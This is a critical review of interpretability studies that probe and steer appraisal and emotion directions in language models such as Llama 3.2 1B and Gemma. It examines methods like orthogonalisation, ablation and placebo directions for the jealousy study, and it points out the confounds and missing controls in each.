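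If the cosine is 0.95 instead, $v_2$ is about (0.95, 0.31). The remainder is about (0.10, −0.30), with a length of 0.31. At unit length it is (0.31, −0.95), which is about 72 degrees from the original pleasantness direction. A push of 5 moves the pleasantness readout by 1.6. Moving it by 4 takes a push of 12.8, most of which serves to keep the goal support readout unchanged. Such a large push is more likely to disrupt the rest of the model's computation.

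Projection also makes errors larger relative to what remains. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of $v_1$ is an eighth of the remainder when the cosine is 0.6, but almost a third when it is 0.95. Reporting how much of each direction remains after the projection is a useful safeguard. Tak and colleagues rescale $z$ to unit length before steering and don't report this figure.

The result also depends on which appraisals go into $V$. crowd-enVENT has separate ratings for pleasantness and unpleasantness, which are near opposites. Joy averages 4.7 for pleasantness and 1.3 for unpleasantness, while sadness averages 1.2 and 4.7. If $V$ included unpleasantness, the projection could remove most of what the pleasantness direction is meant to capture. To change two appraisals together, Tak and colleagues add the two directions and project out only the appraisals they want to hold fixed.

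If the model uses one general representation of "good for this person" for both pleasantness and goal support, the projection would remove the part that the model uses. Steering along the remainder might then fail to change the emotion, but that would not show that the original appraisal was irrelevant.

### Where the appraisals become readable

Tak and colleagues tested their appraisal regressions in Llama 3.2 1B on new events and scored the predictions with $R^2$. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than guessing the average rating every time.

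The appraisals were not linearly readable in the early layers, where attention has moved little information about the story to the last token. Prediction improved towards the middle of the model and, as with emotions, levelled off after layer 10. Regressions on the feed-forward outputs gave much the same results as those on the residual stream.

Some appraisals are also harder to predict than others. When Troiano and colleagues trained a separate text model to classify appraisals as high or low, it reached an F1 of .88 for pleasantness but .73 for others' responsibility (other-agency). The direction for other-agency, which matters most for anger, may therefore be less reliable than the one for pleasantness.

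### Large cosines from weak probes

Tak and colleagues then compared the appraisal directions with the weights of their emotion probes. For appraisal $a$ and emotion $e$, with emotion weights $w_e$, they computed the cosine

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,e) = \frac{v_a^\top w_e}{\lVert v_a\rVert\,\lVert w_e\rVert}$$

Tak and colleagues did this for pleasantness and other-agency in Llama 3.2 1B, and found cosines consistent with appraisal theory at every layer. The cosines were largest in the early layers and close to zero in the last. They conclude that appraisals provide a foundation for the model's emotion representations, and that the two separate in later layers, starting around layer 10.

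The largest cosines are hard to interpret because they come from the layers where the appraisal probes work worst. If a regression can barely predict pleasantness from an activation, its weights are a poor guide to how the model represents pleasantness, even if they resemble other vectors.

Correlated labels alone could make the cosines agree with appraisal theory, even if the activations contained no information. If we replaced the activations with random numbers, a regression would still find some weights that happened to fit the training stories. Since joyful stories tend to have high pleasantness ratings, the weights for joy and for pleasantness would fit many of the same chance patterns. With ordinary least-squares regression, the expected cosine between them would be roughly the correlation between the two sets of labels.

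Early activations contain some information, as the better results from non-linear emotion probes show. But a probe can easily fit the data by chance when each activation has 2,048 numbers and there may be only a few thousand stories.

Two checks would help. Researchers could shuffle the activations among the stories while keeping each story's emotion and appraisal labels together, because any remaining cosines would come from the labels. They could also fit the appraisal probes on one half of the stories and the emotion probes on the other, so that both sets of probes don't fit the same chance patterns. Tak and colleagues report neither check, so the early cosines are weak evidence that the model builds emotions from appraisals.

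The cosines around layers 9 and 10 are more credible because the probes work better there. They also make the steering results harder to interpret, since steering along the pleasantness direction may partly be steering along the joy direction.

### Directions that follow the wording

A direction may predict the ratings well because it tracks some superficial property of the texts. In crowd-enVENT, descriptions of joy and pride average about 19 words, not counting punctuation, compared with about 22 for anger and fear. Length could contribute slightly to a pleasantness direction, but it cannot explain much, because descriptions of relief and trust also average about 22 words. Vocabulary is probably a bigger concern, since "spider" and "night" are among the most frequent nouns in descriptions of fear, and "degree" and "award" are among the most frequent in descriptions of pride.

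Shou and Guan saw signs of this problem. Some of their directions separated the matched texts well in very early layers but poorly when applied to later ones. They suggest that the early directions reflected surface cues such as sentence length. Their test is not conclusive, because a model could also represent the same appraisal along different directions at different layers.

A more direct check is to fit the direction on some topics and test it on others, with text length balanced between high and low ratings. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead finds the main patterns of variation in neutral text, removes them from each emotion direction, and evaluates both versions. If a direction loses its effect after the removal, much of it may have reflected generic wording.

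The prompt can introduce its own confound. Shou and Guan asked the model to rate the other person's advantage as "High" or "Low" and recorded its activation just before the answer, so the resulting direction may partly encode the word "High". Repeating the extraction with different answer words would show how much the direction depends on them.

### Writers' ratings and readers' texts

The regression uses the writer's ratings, but the model, like the readers in crowd-enVENT, has only the text. Those readers' ratings were slightly closer to each other (an average error of 1.48 points) than to the writer's (1.57). Others' responsibility had one of the largest gaps between the two errors.

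A low $R^2$ may therefore mean that the model does not represent the appraisal, or that it represents a sensible reader's judgement that differs from the writer's. Training on writers' labels does not remove this ambiguity. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) trained a model on writers' emotion labels, and that model scored about 36% higher against readers' labels than against writers' labels.

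Models can still learn something about the writers. Troiano and colleagues' text model, trained on writers' ratings, had an average error of 1.40 points, slightly lower than the 1.46 for the combined judgement of five readers. Part of this advantage may come from learning how writers typically use the scale. Readers, for instance, tended to overestimate how far events violated laws or social norms.

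Researchers could fit one direction to the writers' ratings and another to the readers', using the events that both groups rated, and then compare the two directions. The most useful events would be those that writers and readers rated on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. *CAREBench* (2026) selects such cases to test models' answers, and researchers could also use them to test a probe.

Readers' ratings would not fully separate the appraisals, because readers also confuse them. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), annotators had difficulty distinguishing responsibility from control over the event. A model trained on human writing may well fail to distinguish them too.

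### Appraisals that do not lie along a line

Both methods assume that the model represents an appraisal linearly, meaning that one direction works for every event and equal steps along it correspond to equal changes in the appraisal. Either assumption could be false. For example, the direction from very unpleasant events to neutral ones could differ from the direction from neutral events to very pleasant ones.

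Researchers can test whether a single direction captures the appraisal across its whole scale by computing separate mean differences for the lower and upper halves and checking whether they align. They can also compare the linear regression with a small neural network. If the network predicts the ratings much better on new events, the activation contains information about the appraisal that a single direction misses. Tak and colleagues made this comparison for emotions but reported only linear probes for appraisals.

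A concept may also need several directions. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the main directions of variation in activations from 100 pairs of sentences per concept. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the top ten directions contained at least 95% of the mean difference, along with other variation that a single vector can't capture. Some of that variation reflects style and context rather than sentiment.

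Their results also suggest a limit to orthogonalisation. They compared a set of ten directions for sentiment with a set of ten for depression and found an overlap of about 0.34, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). When two concepts share several dimensions, removing one direction may leave much of the overlap in place.

### Perpendicular directions and independent causes

Perpendicular directions in a model can have strongly correlated readouts, just as people's heights and weights are correlated even though we plot them on perpendicular axes. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves more generally that whether two vectors are perpendicular doesn't determine whether their readouts are statistically independent.

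In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the cosines between appraisal and emotion directions are near zero, but the appraisal probes still work, and the ratings they predict are correlated with emotions. The readouts of pleasantness and joy must therefore still be related, even though their directions are almost perpendicular. Correlating the readouts across new events would check this.

Small cosines are also common in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that simulated models with enough dimensions tend to learn nearly perpendicular representations of concepts, whether or not the concepts depend on each other.

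Two directions can also be perpendicular on one measure of angle and overlap on another. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) rescales the space according to how its vectors vary together before measuring angles, rather than using the ordinary cosine. The study found that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular after rescaling, but it warns that rescaling a large space can produce this result by itself.

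Orthogonalisation guarantees that steering along the pleasantness direction leaves the goal support readout unchanged at the layer where researchers steer. The two appraisals may still not be causally independent, because later layers can use the change in pleasantness to compute a new estimate of goal support. To detect this, researchers can steer at layer 9 and read goal support at layer 10 or 11, using probes trained on those layers. If goal support rises there, steering changed both appraisals.

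## Changing one appraisal and reading the emotion

Once researchers have a direction for an appraisal, they can push a model's activations along it to raise or lower the appraisal and see which emotion the model names. Tak and colleagues did this in 2025. An earlier group had tried a cruder method, switching off the parts of a model that seemed to represent an appraisal.

### An earlier experiment: switching off neurons

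Li, Su and colleagues asked whether a system can learn enough about emotions from language alone to infer them (*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, 2023; published in *iScience* in 2024). They used RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Its feed-forward units contain 36,864 artificial neurons, each producing one number.

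The texts came from GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, RoBERTa had to answer yes or no to whether a comment expressed it. Li and colleagues trained a sequence of 100 vectors for each emotion to serve as the question instead of words, and left the model's own parameters unchanged. Accuracy ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

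Li and colleagues then chose 14 attributes on which emotions differ. Two were pleasantness and arousal, and six were similarities to typical facial expressions. The other six were appraisals: control, fairness, expectedness, novelty, how much the event related to oneself, and how much it related to other people. To get the appraisal ratings, they asked 299 people to recall an emotional event and rate it on 38 items, then condensed the items into six scales.

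To find the neurons for an attribute, Li and colleagues gave RoBERTa the 27 trained questions without a comment. For each pair of emotions, they compared the difference in a neuron's activation with the difference in people's ratings of that attribute. A neuron ranked high for fairness if emotions with very different fairness ratings also produced very different activations in it. They then set the 1,500 to 6,000 highest-ranking neurons to zero while the model judged new comments, and did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

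Removing the attribute neurons reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, most clearly when 4,000 neurons (about 11% of the total) were removed. Twelve of the 14 attributes contributed significantly for at least one number of neurons removed. The exceptions were similarity to a disgusted face and how far the event related to oneself, and the second of these fits poorly with appraisal theory. Li and colleagues also asked 61 people to judge how similar the 27 emotions are. The attributes that best explained those judgements tended to be the ones whose removal reduced RoBERTa's accuracy most, with an average correlation of .47.

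The comparison with random neurons is a strength, because removing 11% of a model's neurons could easily do damage whatever they represent. But appraisal theory makes a more specific prediction, that removing the neurons for other people's involvement should reduce accuracy on anger more than on sadness. Li and colleagues mainly report the average loss over all 27 emotions. When they tested whether the emotions split into groups that depended more or less on a given attribute, they found no significant evidence of this.

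The neuron selection also limits the conclusion. RoBERTa had no event to evaluate when the neurons were selected, so a "fairness neuron" may represent how unfair anger-provoking events usually are, as part of the concept of anger. Removing it could make RoBERTa worse at recognizing anger without changing any evaluation of the comment.

### Pushing along an appraisal direction

Tak and colleagues kept every neuron and added a vector to the residual stream:

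$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the last token, and $z$ is the appraisal's direction after subtracting the part it shares with the other appraisals. Dividing $z$ by its length makes the change to $x$ $|\beta|$ units long. A positive $\beta$ raises the appraisal and a negative one lowers it.

Their main results come from layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, with pushes of 1, 2 and 4 units. They applied each push to every event the model had originally labelled correctly and counted how often each of the 13 emotion labels scored highest, using the counts without a push as the baseline.

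It helps to know how far a push of a given length moves the appraisal itself. Since $z = (I-P)v$, where $v$ is the original direction, $v^\top z = \lVert z\rVert^2$. The readout of the appraisal therefore changes by

$$\Delta(v^\top x) = \beta\,\frac{v^\top z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \beta\lVert z\rVert$$

The readout is in points on the five-point rating scale. If $\lVert z\rVert$ is 0.5, a push of 4 raises the estimated rating by 2 points, which is a large but believable change. If $\lVert z\rVert$ is 0.05, the same push raises it by only 0.2 points. Tak and colleagues don't report $\lVert z\rVert$ for each appraisal, so a push of 4 could be a large change in one appraisal and a small change in another. So we can't tell from their charts whether pleasantness or other-agency has the stronger influence on the model's answers.

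### Which emotions the model named

Tak and colleagues show the results in bar charts, without giving the percentages. The table lists the changes they describe for pushes in the middle layers, alongside what appraisal theory predicts. The last six rows cover pushes on two appraisals at once.

| Push | Labels that became more common | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness up | Joy, pride | Joy, pride |
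| Pleasantness down | Sadness, guilt, anger | Sadness, guilt, anger, fear |
| Other-agency up | Anger | Anger, if the event is unwelcome |
| Other-agency down | Guilt | Guilt, sadness or fear if the event is unwelcome; pride or joy if it is welcome |
| Pleasantness up, other-agency up | Joy | Gratitude (not on the list) |
| Pleasantness up, other-agency down | Pride, with no joy left | Pride or joy, depending on the cause |
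| Pleasantness down, other-agency up | Anger | Anger |
| Pleasantness down, other-agency down | Guilt and fear, with no anger left | Guilt, sadness or fear |
| Pleasantness up, predictability down | Surprise, in place of pride | Surprise |
| Pleasantness down, predictability down | Fear more than anger | Fear |

The effects grew as $\beta$ increased. For changes to predictability alone, Tak and colleagues say only that the shift in the middle layers was "theoretically plausible". They name emotions only for changes to more than one appraisal at once.

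Pleasantness is the least demanding test, since a model that represented only good and bad would probably pass it. Raising pleasantness in the middle layers also produced more surprise, which is odd because surprises can be good or bad. This is possibly because the models' representations of joy and surprise overlap. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) studied the internal features that influence emotion answers in seven Gemma and Llama models. The features for joy and surprise tended to be active on the same texts, with an average correlation of .30. An intervention that strengthens joy could therefore also strengthen surprise.

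Other-agency is a better test because anger and guilt are both unpleasant. Raising it produced more anger and lowering it produced more guilt. Ellsworth and Smith's students showed the same pattern when they recalled events someone else had caused and events they had caused themselves.

However, the bars show only the total for each label. Suppose lowering other-agency adds 100 guilt answers. This supports the theory if those stories were previously labelled "anger", but goes against it if they were labelled "joy", because a happy event that nobody else caused should lead to pride. Tak and colleagues published a diagram of how individual labels changed for pleasantness, but not for other-agency. They also call several of the increases significant without reporting a statistical test.

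The paper is introduced with an example in which more self-agency turns sadness into guilt, but that push is not among those reported. The nearest one lowers other-agency, which is not the same as raising self-agency. If nobody else caused an event, it may be the person's own doing, which fits guilt, or just bad luck, which fits sadness.

Tak (2025) goes further than the experiments in an essay for the general public, *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)*. He presents the change from sadness to guilt as a finding, adds that reducing perceived threat "softens responses from alarm to calm reflection", and claims that such changes leave the facts and grammar of the output intact. But threat is not among the dataset's 21 appraisals, and the steering experiments measured only which of 13 labels scored highest, which can't show what would happen to the facts or grammar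 of a longer answer.

### Two appraisals at once

For the combined pushes, Tak and colleagues project out only the appraisals they hold fixed:

$$z_{\mathcal{A}} = (I-P_{\mathcal{B}})\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\gamma_a v_a$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of appraisals to change, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set to hold fixed, and $\gamma_a$ is +1 to raise appraisal $a$ or −1 to lower it. The researchers then rescale the result to unit length and multiply it by $\beta$, as before.

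The paper is inconsistent about how pleasantness and other-agency were changed. The main text describes promoting both appraisals at once and reports that pride increased and joy disappeared, but according to the chart's caption, raising both increased joy. The appendix resolves this by specifying that pride replaced joy when other-agency was lowered. The main text probably left out that detail.

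The appendix's version also fits appraisal theory better. To feel pride, a person must see the event as their own doing, so making someone else responsible should weaken it. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride, and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency. If a neighbour had baked the cobbler and brought it round, the writer would more naturally feel gratitude. Gratitude is not one of the 13 labels, so joy is a reasonable substitute.

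The complete disappearance of joy is harder to explain. Good weather is pleasant and caused by nobody, so under Roseman's theory it should bring joy. The human evidence doesn't suggest such a sharp division either. In Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis, self-agency separated pride from joy, while other-agency was almost unrelated to either. Perhaps many of crowd-enVENT's pleasant events with low other-agency are personal achievements like the cobbler. The direction for low other-agency might then contain something like "I did this", even though the formula treats self-agency as a separate appraisal.

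Two appraisals also don't always determine the emotion. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, a combination the theory associates with anger, but felt fear. Pushing the model towards anger on this story would match the table but make its answer less accurate.

The formula also adds the original regression weights, which can differ in length. If the two directions are perpendicular to each other and to everything in $\mathcal{B}$, but have lengths 3 and 1, a combined push of 4 moves the activation about 3.8 units along the first and 1.3 along the second. The experiment would then mostly change one appraisal, even though it is labeled as changing two. Researchers could avoid this by rescaling the directions to equal length before adding them, or by choosing the weights so that both estimated ratings change by the same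 number of points.

### Adding the emotion directly

Tak and colleagues also tried skipping the appraisals and pushing along the direction for an emotion, using the weights $w_e$ of their emotion probe:

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{w_e}{\lVert w_e\rVert}$$

They scored the result from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means every answer changed to the target emotion, and 0 means nothing changed. A negative score means the push backfired and made correct answers wrong.

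Adding an emotion direction had little success in the early layers but worked much better after layer 9, especially with a large $\beta$. Changing an appraisal gave sensible results in layers 9 to 11 and had much weaker effects in later layers.

This difference suggests that the two kinds of direction are not interchangeable, but the comparison is not quite fair. The emotion experiment changed three neighbouring layers, while the main appraisal experiment changed only layer 9. Because the residual stream is a running sum, three pushes in similar directions can move it nearly three times as far as one. A fair comparison would use the same layers and the same total push for both.

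### Why the early layers gave strange results

Pushing appraisals in the early layers changed the model's answers, but often not in the way the theory predicts. For example, raising pleasantness with a large $\beta$ reduced the number of joy and pride answers.

Tak and colleagues give two explanations for this. In the main text, they suggest that the middle layers overwrite any earlier change. In the appendix, they suggest that the linear structure of the appraisals has not formed properly by that point.

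Overwriting may well be why early emotion pushes have no effect. The last token receives most of its information about the story around layers 9 to 11, from other tokens that the push didn't touch. That new information could easily outweigh a small change made at layer 2. But if the middle layers had simply overwritten the pleasantness push, the model should have returned to its original answers. Instead, its answers moved in the wrong direction.

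The appendix's explanation fits this better. Appraisal probes predict poorly in the early layers, so their weights may have little to do with pleasantness. A large push along those weights would then be similar to a push in an arbitrary direction, and could disturb the model's answers without making the event seem more pleasant.

The steering results are another reason to distrust the large cosines between appraisal and emotion directions in the early layers. If those cosines reflected how the model works, raising pleasantness there should have favoured joy, but it did not.

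Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the pleasantness direction at an early layer, such as layer 3, and using the probes from layers 4 to 10 to track the estimated rating. If overwriting is responsible, the rating should rise at first and return to normal by layer 10. If the direction is wrong, the later probes may never show the expected rise. Adding the direction at the words of the story as well as at the last token would also show whether an early change can persist when attention has a chance to pass it on.

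### Why the late layers gave weak results

Tak and colleagues attribute the weak effects in later layers to the near-zero cosines between appraisal and emotion directions there. The argument is easiest to check at the final layer, where the model computes each word's score directly from the residual stream. Llama first divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, $r$, and then compares the result with a vector $u$ for each word. Ignoring the small change in $r$ and the normalisation's learned weights, a push changes the gap between "guilt" and "anger" by about

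$$\Delta(s_{\text{guilt}}-s_{\text{anger}}) \approx \frac{\beta}{r}\,(u_{\text{guilt}}-u_{\text{anger}})^\top\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

If $z$ is perpendicular to the difference between the two word vectors, the push doesn't change which word scores higher. This explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Tak and colleagues measured cosines with the weights of their emotion probes, not with these word vectors.

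The formula suggests another cause. In most transformers, the residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, so $r$ is larger in later layers. A push of 4 units is then a smaller fraction of the activation at layer 15 than at layer 9, and would have less effect even if its direction were equally relevant at both layers. Scaling each push to the typical activation length at its layer would remove this difference.

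Growth in the residual stream probably doesn't fully explain why appraisal directions work less well in the later layers, because adding an emotion direction there still works well. Late interventions also affect another model, Gemma 2 9B. When Shu and colleagues removed the earliest emotion features they had identified in it, fewer than 20% of the correct answers changed, whereas removing the features in the final layers changed up to about 80%. So it seems that an intervention can still change the emotion in the later layers, but an appraisal direction is no longer a good way to do it.

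We would expect this if the model had already used the appraisals by then. But the same pattern could arise if appraisals played no causal role and their directions merely overlapped with emotion directions in the middle layers.

### The criticism that the effects vary across layers

*Do LLMs “Feel”?* (Wang et al., 2026), a study of emotion expression, criticises the appraisal experiment because its effects vary across layers. If the pleasantness direction increases joy at layer 9, reduces it in an early layer and has little effect near the last layer, it doesn't affect the model's emotions consistently.

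A step in a computation should matter only at certain points. A push can work only after the model has extracted the relevant information from the story and before it has computed its answer. An effect of the same size at every layer would be more suspicious, since it might mean that the push was affecting the emotion words directly. Wang and colleagues build circuits from components in different layers and give more weight to layers with a stronger influence on the final emotion.

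The reply explains why effects might be weak in some layers, but not why they reverse in others. To explain the reversals, Tak and colleagues also need to claim that the early directions are poor estimates of the appraisals. This is plausible because the early probes have low accuracy.

Tak and colleagues steered at all 16 layers and put the results from layer 9, where the effects were clearest, in the main text. Highlighting the best of many layers risks mistaking a lucky result for a real effect. The risk is smaller here because patching, ablation and attention patterns had separately identified layers 9 to 11 as important. A more convincing test would use patching to choose a layer in a second model before measuring the effect of steering an appraisal at that layer.

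### Limits of the experiment

Appraisal steering has been reported in only one model. Tak and colleagues located the emotion layers in ten models, but to save computing resources they steered appraisals only in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest. Larger models needed wider windows of layers in the patching experiments, so steering a single layer may affect them less, even if they represent appraisals more accurately.

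The fixed list of labels may also make the effects look sharper than they are. A tiny change can move a label with 30% of the probability ahead of one with 31%, and the story then appears in the chart as a complete switch from one emotion to another. Reporting the change in each label's score would show whether the push had a substantial effect or only reversed the order of two labels with similar scores.

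Another weakness is that Tak and colleagues don't report a control that pushes layer 9 by 4 units in a random direction, although they used random vectors in their ablation experiments. Some labels may be easier to produce than others, whatever the direction of the push. If random pushes often led to anger, for instance, an increase in anger would be weak evidence about the effect of other-agency.

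The failed pushes in the early layers show that disturbing this model doesn't automatically produce the pattern that appraisal theory predicts. The contrast between opposite pushes at layer 9 is also somewhat reassuring, because a general tendency towards anger can't explain why lowering other-agency favours guilt. But neither comparison measures how large an effect to expect by chance at layer 9.

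The mislabelled events that Tak and colleagues excluded could provide a more demanding test, since the model may have estimated an appraisal wrongly in some of them. For example, the writer who organised an aunt's funeral felt proud. If the model outputs "sadness" for this story, a researcher could push its estimated appraisals towards the writer's own ratings and check whether the output changes to "pride". Doing this for thousands of mislabelled stories would test whether correcting the appraisals makes the model more accurate. As a control, the researcher could push the appraisals by the same amount towards another writer's ratings.

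### Correlation and reverse causation

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't settle the causal question. In their limitations section, they write that appraisals may be "merely correlated with emotions" inside the model, or that the causal relationship may run the other way. The emotion did change when they added a vector to change an appraisal, but that vector may contain more than the appraisal.

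Suppose Llama first infers that a story is joyful, and from that infers that the event was pleasant. Changing a pure representation of pleasantness would then come too late to affect the answer. But the regression used to find the pleasantness direction could have included some of the joy direction, because joy predicts pleasantness well. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, moving 4 units along pleasantness also moves 1.2 units along joy, which could change the answer. The subtraction that produces $z$ doesn't prevent this, because it removes only what pleasantness shares with other *appraisals*.

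This possibility could even explain why the effects are strongest in the middle layers. If an appraisal push works only through its overlap with an emotion direction, its effect should depend on the size of the overlap and on how well a direct emotion push works at that layer. Emotion pushes fail in the early layers, where the overlap is large, and succeed in the last layers, where it is close to zero. Only the middle layers combine a reasonably large overlap with reasonably effective emotion pushes. The effects should therefore show a similar peak whether appraisals cause emotions or merely overlap with them.

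Researchers can test the overlap account with the vectors Tak and colleagues already have. For each appraisal, they could calculate the part of the push that moves the activation along the 13 emotion directions, then apply only that part. If this reproduces the changes in the table, the appraisal may have contributed nothing of its own. If the rest of the push also moves the labels as the theory predicts, that strengthens the case that appraisals are causes.

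## Changing the two antecedents of jealousy in eight models

Tak and colleagues steered broad appraisals such as pleasantness in one small model. Shou and Guan applied a similar method to a single emotion, jealousy, in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also included a direction for the day of the week as a control, since it should not affect jealousy.

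They studied social-comparison jealousy, the feeling people have when someone else outdoes them, which many would call envy. They chose it partly because an unpleasant event alone doesn't cause it. A singer who fails an audition may feel sad, but will feel jealous only if someone else did better.

Shou and Guan found four antecedents of jealousy in the psychological literature and kept the two they consider central. *Superiority* means the other person succeeded in the area where the protagonist failed. *Relevance* means the area is important to how the protagonist sees themselves. They left out the other two, how similar the two people are and whether the protagonist does well in some other part of life, because they think these mainly adjust the intensity of jealousy.

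Relevance is an appraisal in the usual sense, but superiority is closer to a fact about the situation, so steering it tests something slightly different from how a character evaluates an event.

### The stories and their labels

The directions came from 200 matched pairs of short texts for each of four concepts: superiority, relevance, jealousy itself and weekday. The texts in a pair were supposed to differ only in that concept. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the pairs, and two researchers screened them.

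Shou and Guan then tested the directions on longer vignettes. Each vignette combines a reason why the area does or doesn't matter to the protagonist, a day (Tuesday or Thursday), the protagonist's failure and the other person's result. In one, a college baseball player who dreams of becoming the ace pitcher stays on the bench while a teammate, Mike, gets the position. In another, the player joined only for course credit, and Mike doesn't make the cut either. This design lets superiority and relevance vary independently, whereas appraisals tend to occur together in descriptions of real events.

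No one rated how jealous the protagonists would feel. Shou and Guan assigned the ratings by rule, on a scale from 1 (no envy) to 5 (malicious envy, which includes wishing for the other person's downfall):

| Other person superior? | Area matters to protagonist? | Jealousy label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |

The 5 is debatable, because a player who loses the position to Mike might feel inadequate (a 3 on this scale) or think the decision unfair (a 4) without wishing Mike any harm.

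The vignettes also vary in more than the two antecedents. When Mike fails, he has "worked very hard", which invites sympathy. When pitching is the protagonist's dream, staying on the bench is more disappointing, whatever happens to Mike. Shou and Guan acknowledge that generated stories may lack the nuances of natural language, and suggest using literary fiction in future tests.

### Reading jealousy from its antecedents

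Shou and Guan extracted each direction by averaging the differences in activations between the two sides of each pair. Directions from the middle-to-late layers ranked new pairs correctly almost 100% of the time. This result is less impressive because they had kept only the pairs on which the model's own answers agreed with the labels. A model that can tell two texts apart when asked probably has activations that separate them.

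They then subtracted from each of the superiority, relevance and weekday directions whatever it shared with the other two. They did not subtract the jealousy direction.

For each vignette, they computed a jealousy score by projecting the activation onto the jealousy direction, and factor scores by projecting it onto the three separated directions. After standardising the scores, they fitted a regression at each of the middle-to-late layers:

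$$\tilde{s}_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\tilde{s}_{\text{superiority}} + \beta_2\tilde{s}_{\text{relevance}} + \beta_3\tilde{s}_{\text{weekday}}$$

Superiority and relevance had strong positive coefficients in all eight models, while the coefficient for weekday was near zero. In the later layers, the regression fitted well and the jealousy score correlated strongly with the labels. Shou and Guan show these results in charts and heatmaps without stating the values. They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a linear combination of its antecedents.

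However, both sides of the equation are computed from the same activation. If the jealousy direction were 0.6 times the superiority direction plus 0.8 times the relevance direction, the jealousy score would equal the same combination of the factor scores for any text, even a recipe, and the fit would be perfect. Some overlap is likely, since a pair of stories written to differ in jealousy will often also differ in whether a rival succeeds.

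In the regression, jealousy scores are associated with superiority and relevance scores but not with weekday scores. The regression is correlational, although one heatmap caption calls the coefficients "causal" weights. Shou and Guan recognise that they need an intervention to show that the directions affect the model's answers.

### Steering jealousy up and down

Shou and Guan used steering to try to raise jealousy in vignettes labelled 1 or 2 and to lower it in vignettes labelled 5, because a story that already has the highest jealousy rating leaves no room for an increase. The outcome was the model's expected rating on the 1–5 scale.

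Before steering, they also filtered the vignettes by the model's rating, keeping low-jealousy stories rated 2.5 or less and high-jealousy stories rated 2.5 or more. The second condition is lenient, because a story labelled 5 could stay in the high group even if the model rated it 2.6. The filter also removes stories where the model's rating clearly conflicts with the rule, so the results describe only cases where the model's ratings roughly matched the rule before steering.

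Steering added or subtracted $\alpha$ times a separated direction of length 1. Shou and Guan set $\alpha$ to 15 for the Llama and Qwen models and 3,000 for the Gemma models. Gemma's activations are much larger, so the difference in $\alpha$ doesn't show that Gemma was 200 times harder to steer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that researchers usually report steering strengths in raw units, without adjusting for the size of each model's activations. A strength of 15 could also be a mild change to the activations of one Llama or Qwen model and a drastic change to those of another.

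A fixed push is also relatively larger in the early layers, which may partly explain why steering had erratic effects there. Shou and Guan attribute these effects to poorly formed representations.

Steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers of most models. Adding superiority or relevance raised the jealousy rating and subtracting either lowered it, while steering along the weekday direction had little effect or moved the rating slightly the wrong way. Relevance was slightly better at raising jealousy, and superiority at lowering it.

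Shou and Guan give the most detail for Gemma-3-12B, where steering was reliable from layer 23 onwards and worked best at layer 23. At that layer, steering either antecedent shifted the ratings substantially in both directions, while steering weekday barely changed them. The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the layer for its strong effect. Choosing the layer on half of the vignettes and measuring the effect on the other half would avoid this.

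They also tried removing a factor's direction at layer 23 by projection:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h^\top \hat{z})\,\hat{z}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat{z}$ is the factor's separated direction. The jealousy rating clearly fell. Projection is a useful addition because it removes only what the activation already contains along that direction and doesn't require the researcher to choose a strength. It can still be a large change. If the activations for ordinary stories all lie far from zero along $\hat{z}$, setting that component to zero gives the model an unusual activation. Shou and Guan report projection only for Gemma-3-12B, because they expected other parts of models such as Llama to compensate for the missing direction.

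The steering results are the study's main causal evidence. Steering with the extracted directions can change a model's rating of jealousy, and the results are broadly similar in three model families. This is a considerable advance on testing a single 1-billion-parameter model.

The results don't support all the uses that Shou and Guan propose, such as detecting whether an AI system secretly resents a user's success. The models rated the jealousy of people in stories, and Shou and Guan didn't test whether steering changes how a model treats users or other AI systems.

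### What the weekday placebo rules out

Weekday is a placebo factor, a theoretically irrelevant feature that researchers manipulate in the same way as the real factors. Shou and Guan cite studies suggesting that Tuesdays and Thursdays hardly affect people's negative moods. They extracted, separated and scaled the weekday direction like the others, and used the same $\alpha$ for all three directions in each model. If a push of that size in any direction raised jealousy ratings, a push in the weekday direction should have raised them too.

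This is worth checking because control directions can have their own effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

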